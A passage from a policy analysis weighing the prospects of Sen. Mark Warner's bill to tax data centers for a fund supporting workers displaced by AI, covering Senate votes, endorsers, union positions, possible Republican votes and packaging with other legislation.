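The law directs federal regulators to make large data centers cover the cost of their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Sen. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who helped write it, says data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). That is about $35 billion more than under the previous policy. Warner's tax change would ultimately cost AI companies only around $5 billion, so if Heinrich's figure is right, Congress has just imposed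 a much larger cost on data centers than Warner would.

The kind of charge seems to matter more than its size. A utility that builds a power line for a data center can calculate the cost and bill the data center. But if a bank decides to hire fewer analysts, no one can trace that decision to a particular data center. Republicans can also describe a power charge as protecting households from someone else's bill, while Warner's plan would raise a company's taxes to pay for a government program.

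The principle that data centers should pay for their power has wider support than the 73 votes reflect. The House passed an earlier bill on data centers' energy costs by 417 to 3, according to Money Talks News' *Senators Split Over Bill Addressing Data Center Power Costs* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked it because they thought it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

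Many of the 25 senators who voted no in November also want data centers to cover their own costs. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Jeff Merkley of Oregon told Greenwood this, but objected to other parts of the bill, including weaker environmental protections. Wyden, Warren, Kelly and Sanders, who have all proposed new taxes on data centers or AI companies, also voted no. So did Tim Kaine, Virginia's other senator, but Warner did not.

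The vote is weak evidence of support for a tax. Roughly 50 of the 73 senators who voted for the bill were Republicans, and the bill also offered them faster approval for pipelines and power plants. Warner would need to keep at least a few of them while winning back Democrats who opposed the bill.

### Supporters, rivals and possible Republican votes

The fund bill's announced supporters are policy specialists. Sen. Mark Warner's office published endorsements from Veronica Goodman of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and Shalin Jyotishi of New America. Neither represents a large group of voters or an industry that could pressure undecided senators.

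The Chesapeake Bay Foundation, the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter and the U.S. Green Building Council back the disclosure bill. The council runs LEED, so it has an interest in the bill. Warner could lose these supporters if he combined his two bills and dropped the LEED exception to raise more money.

Technology companies have supported Warner's bills to study AI's effects. Microsoft "strongly supports" the commission he proposed with Rounds, according to Senator Warner's office (2026), and four leading AI companies backed his voluntary data bill. But the list of endorsements for the fund bill includes no technology companies.

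Data center owners are likely to oppose Warner's proposal. The real estate lobby has already objected to the slower write-offs in Wyden's plan, which Warner's also includes. Some companies might still prefer Warner's plan if they thought Congress would otherwise pass a permanent tax on their revenue. The Fund would also address some of the public anger at their industry.

Unions could be divided. Labor groups praised the permitting law, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026). Construction unions gain work from new data centers, so they may dislike anything that could slow building. Unions for office workers would have more reason to support a fund for people whose jobs AI changes. No union is among the fund bill's announced endorsers, even though the bill would give labor groups a third of the Board's outside seats.

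Warner's main difficulty among Democrats is competition from other proposals. Wyden and Kelly want broader taxes, and Sanders would halt construction first. These senators might accept Warner's tax as a first step, or they might reject it because companies would recover most of the money.

The obvious Republicans to approach have already worked on related bills. Hawley, Rounds and Budd each joined Warner on a bill about AI and work, and Moreno has his own plan to cancel out state and local tax breaks for data centers. But none of them cosponsored the fund bill when Warner introduced it, and supporting a tax would be a much bigger step than supporting better data. Even if all four supported the fund bill, Warner would have no votes to spare if it moved as an ordinary bill.

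### Joining a larger package

The fund bill will also have to compete with other legislation for Congress's time. House Democratic leaders plan to begin with healthcare, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). *Here's what Democrats will do with their new majorities* (Cusack, 2026) described the party's leaders as vague about their legislative agenda. Warner also has other AI bills to promote. In September, he told reporters he had "a basket full of legislation," according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). That day he planned to ask the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, though he didn't expect it to work.

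A larger tax or AI package may therefore be the most realistic route. Wyden could include Warner's worker fund in his plan, since both proposals would deny bonus depreciation to data centers. Republicans would want something in return, as they did in the permitting law. That could be a national AI standard that replaces state rules. Many technology companies want such a standard, but some Democrats would oppose it.

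If Congress had delayed the permitting law, Democrats could have asked for money for displaced workers in exchange for faster permits. The law would have been a useful bargaining chip because it should make power easier to obtain, and Blum calls power the biggest obstacle to getting AI infrastructure running. Merkley and Wyden were among the Democrats who wanted to wait until their party had more influence in the new Congress, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026).

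Warner would also have to keep the tax change and the training programs together, because negotiators could put the first in a tax bill and the second in a separate rewrite of WIOA. If only the tax passed, the money would go to the general budget, and if only the programs passed, the Fund would have no dedicated revenue. Drafters could prevent either outcome by making each part take effect only once the other had become law.
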